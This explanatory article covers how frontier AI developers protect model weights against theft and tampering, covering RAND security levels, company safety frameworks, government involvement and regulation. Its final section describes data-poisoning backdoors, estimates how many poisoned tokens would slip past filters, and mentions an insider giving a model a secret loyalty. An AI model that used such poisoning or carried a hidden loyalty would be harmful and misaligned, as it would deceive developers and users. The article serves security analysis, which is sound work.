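The rating covers theft of the weights, and other kinds of access may be easier. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key to several Anthropic models, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release. Mythos Preview remained reachable for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and the contractors did not reach any weights.

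A company can also fall on the scale even if its defences stay the same, because AI tools can make each class of attacker more capable. Anthropic expects attackers to improve faster than defences, and theft to become more tempting as it blocks other ways of getting at its models, such as distillation.

### Whom do the companies promise to stop?

Frontier developers publish safety frameworks that describe the precautions they will take as their models become more capable. Anthropic calls the third set of precautions in its framework ASL-3. ASL-3 is narrower than RAND's similarly named third level, SL3, because SL3 covers insiders in general.

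In May 2025, Anthropic further narrowed the range of attackers it commits to stopping. Until then, the only insiders it had explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new wording excludes "both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders". Anthropic called the revision minor, but it puts an engineer recruited by a foreign intelligence service out of scope even if the engineer is clumsy, along with a skilled insider who steals without any link to a state. Measures against criminals will still hinder such people, but Anthropic no longer commits to stopping them.

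Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that the company rewrote the whole policy in 2026 partly because some safeguards are difficult for one company to achieve alone. The latest version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, opens with recommendations for the whole industry.

OpenAI's framework bases its controls on the model's abilities rather than the attacker's. A model that reaches "Critical" capability, or that OpenAI expects to reach it, requires extra safety and security controls during development, even if OpenAI never releases it. OpenAI has already rated Astra's hacking abilities as Critical. But *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes the details of those controls as vague or missing, so outsiders can't tell which attackers the controls should stop.

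Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale directly. Its September 2025 framework recommended levels from SL2 for some dangerous abilities to SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. SL4 would protect against most state operations, so the framework is the most ambitious of the three as written. But it recommends SL4 only once a model has that ability.

Developers who sign the European Union's code of practice, published in July 2025, agree to name the attackers they intend to stop. The list has to include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the developer expects. A company should therefore include foreign governments if it expects them to attack, but the code leaves that judgement largely to the company. None of the four documents contains an unconditional promise to stop a leading state's top-priority operation.

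### Is stronger security worth the delay?

Rosen says better protection would require companies to isolate their systems, control their suppliers more tightly and give employees less access, all of which could slow research. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

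They also argued about limits on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Frontier models take up terabytes, and copying a two-terabyte file at one megabyte per second would take 23 days, which gives the defender time to notice. Written answers to customers are tiny by comparison, so supporters thought the limits could work without much inconvenience. Critics thought the limits would severely harm legitimate work and still not stop thieves.

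The experts disagreed most about the value of the highest security levels. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. SL5 would be a poor investment if either group is right.

Theft can also shorten a company's lead. Suppose that a developer is six months ahead of a foreign rival, that stronger security would shorten that lead by two months, and that theft would wipe it out. If the security cut the chance of theft to 10 per cent, the developer could expect to keep 3.6 months of its lead (90 per cent of four). It would do better without the security only if the chance of theft were then below 40 per cent. These numbers are invented, but when theft is likely, slowing down to improve security can preserve more of a lead.

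The trade-off is worse when the rival is another American company, which could use those two months to get ahead. A developer that strengthens its security alone bears the whole burden, while others also benefit from keeping a dangerous model away from people who would misuse it.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes, as a compromise, that companies first apply stronger security to models they use internally. These include the most capable unreleased models, versions without safeguards, and models that researchers have trained to misbehave. Companies would protect the riskier ones at least well enough to resist standard state operations. RAND doubted that existing products could defend any internet-connected system against a determined state, but an internal model doesn't need to be connected in the way a public chatbot does.

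Companies increasingly use internal models to do AI research, so isolating those models would slow the work that matters most in the AI race. But it would also protect the models that a foreign state would most want to steal, so it is sensible to start with them even if isolating them is more disruptive than it first appears.

### Government help and government control

RAND expected companies to need the national security community's help to reach SL5. Vetting is the clearest example, because a company can interview an applicant's friends but presumably can't look the applicant up in intelligence files. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting could ever be good enough, and suggest that the government could help through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers.

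Banerjee and Aarne want intelligence agencies to try to break into AI companies and report what they find. Their model is a 1997 exercise called Eligible Receiver, in which an NSA team used only publicly available tools to simulate attacks on US military networks and infrastructure, and found the defences inadequate. Their proposed programme would begin with one or two volunteer companies and could become compulsory by its third year for developers with large federal contracts.

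They also propose a new centre where companies and agencies would exchange warnings about attacks. Meserole (2026), the head of the Frontier Model Forum, argues in *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony to Congress, for strengthening existing channels instead, because trusted relationships work faster than new institutions. Banerjee and Aarne object that the Forum's channel lacks government participation and the legal protection companies need to share sensitive information. Bringing agencies into the existing channel and giving it that protection could address both concerns.

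*AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* favours a public-private partnership but concedes that government involvement carries risks. One is that deciding who gets a security clearance would give the government a say in whom a company employs. It could exclude many of the foreign researchers American developers rely on, or delay approvals to pressure a company during a dispute. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic gives developers reason to take that possibility seriously.

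The SL5 draft avoids some of this by replacing government clearances with the company's own vetting and letting its chief security officer approve the buildings. That limits the government's role, but the officer who checks the defences then works for the chief executive, who is one of the people the defences may need to stop.

### Should the law require it?

Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who also led intelligence operations at the NSA, told the Financial Times that AI companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". The argument for requiring more is that a company bears only part of the damage if someone steals its model, so it will tend to spend too little on preventing theft. A legal requirement would also stop competitors from gaining an advantage by neglecting security.

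*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests first requiring companies to tell the government how they protect their weights and training, then making the rules stricter as models grow more capable. There is some precedent in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries, where RAND has studied how regulators enforce security.

The main objection is that companies may follow a checklist instead of looking for their own weak points. RAND warned about this when it published the levels, and said that judging whether a real system meets them is difficult and even controversial. A detailed law could also go out of date quickly because attackers' tools change every few months.

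The case for legally requiring SL3 is much stronger than the case for requiring SL5. SL3 has a published standard, which RAND thinks companies can meet within a year. Nobody has yet shown how to run a frontier developer at SL5, so a law requiring it today would either shut companies down or encourage them to pretend to comply. But requiring SL3 would not keep out states, the attackers Rosen and Neuberger worry about most.

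### Do defences against theft also stop tampering?

RAND designed its security levels to stop people from copying weights, and deliberately left out attacks that change a model. Some of the measures also protect against those attacks. For example, it is harder to swap in a doctored model when fewer people can reach the weights and two of them have to approve each sensitive action.

Other measures do almost nothing against tampering. A limit on outgoing data can delay a thief who needs to remove terabytes, but it doesn't block poisoned documents from coming in. The 250 documents that planted a backdoor in the poisoning experiments amount to only a megabyte or two of text.

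Filtering the data is harder than it sounds. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a model trained on 100 trillion tokens and a filter that catches 99.9 per cent of poisoned text. If 250 documents of 1,150 tokens have to get through, the attacker needs to submit 1,000 times as many, which is

250 × 1,150 × 1,000 ≈ 287 million tokens,

or about 0.0003 per cent of the training data. With a filter that catches 99 per cent, a tenth of that would be enough. The example assumes that the experiments' result holds for a vastly larger model. If it does, a filter that would be excellent for most purposes could let through enough poison to plant a simple backdoor. A stricter one would also throw away more good data and make the model worse.

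To guard against tampering, the SL5 draft would require companies to hold all outside data in a separate area until software and people had checked it. But Thiergart and colleagues accept that no existing method reliably detects data poisoned by a sophisticated attacker. A company could therefore meet every other requirement in the draft and still train on data that a state had poisoned.

Banerjee and Aarne want standards bodies to add protection against tampering to security levels SL3, SL4 and SL5. Companies would record where their data came from and who changed it, and would plant poisoned examples in the data to check that their filters still catch them. Checksums can reveal a change to a finished model, but they are much harder to use during training because the weights change at every step, leaving no fixed copy to compare them with.

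Secrecy can even make tampering easier for some insiders. Dividing the work on data filters among separate teams makes it harder for one employee to learn how to evade them all, but Banerjee and Aarne note that it also concentrates power in the few people who understand the whole system. Weight enclaves involve the same tradeoff. If only 20 people may enter, a foreign spy has fewer employees to recruit, but there are also fewer people who might notice a chief executive giving the model a secret loyalty.
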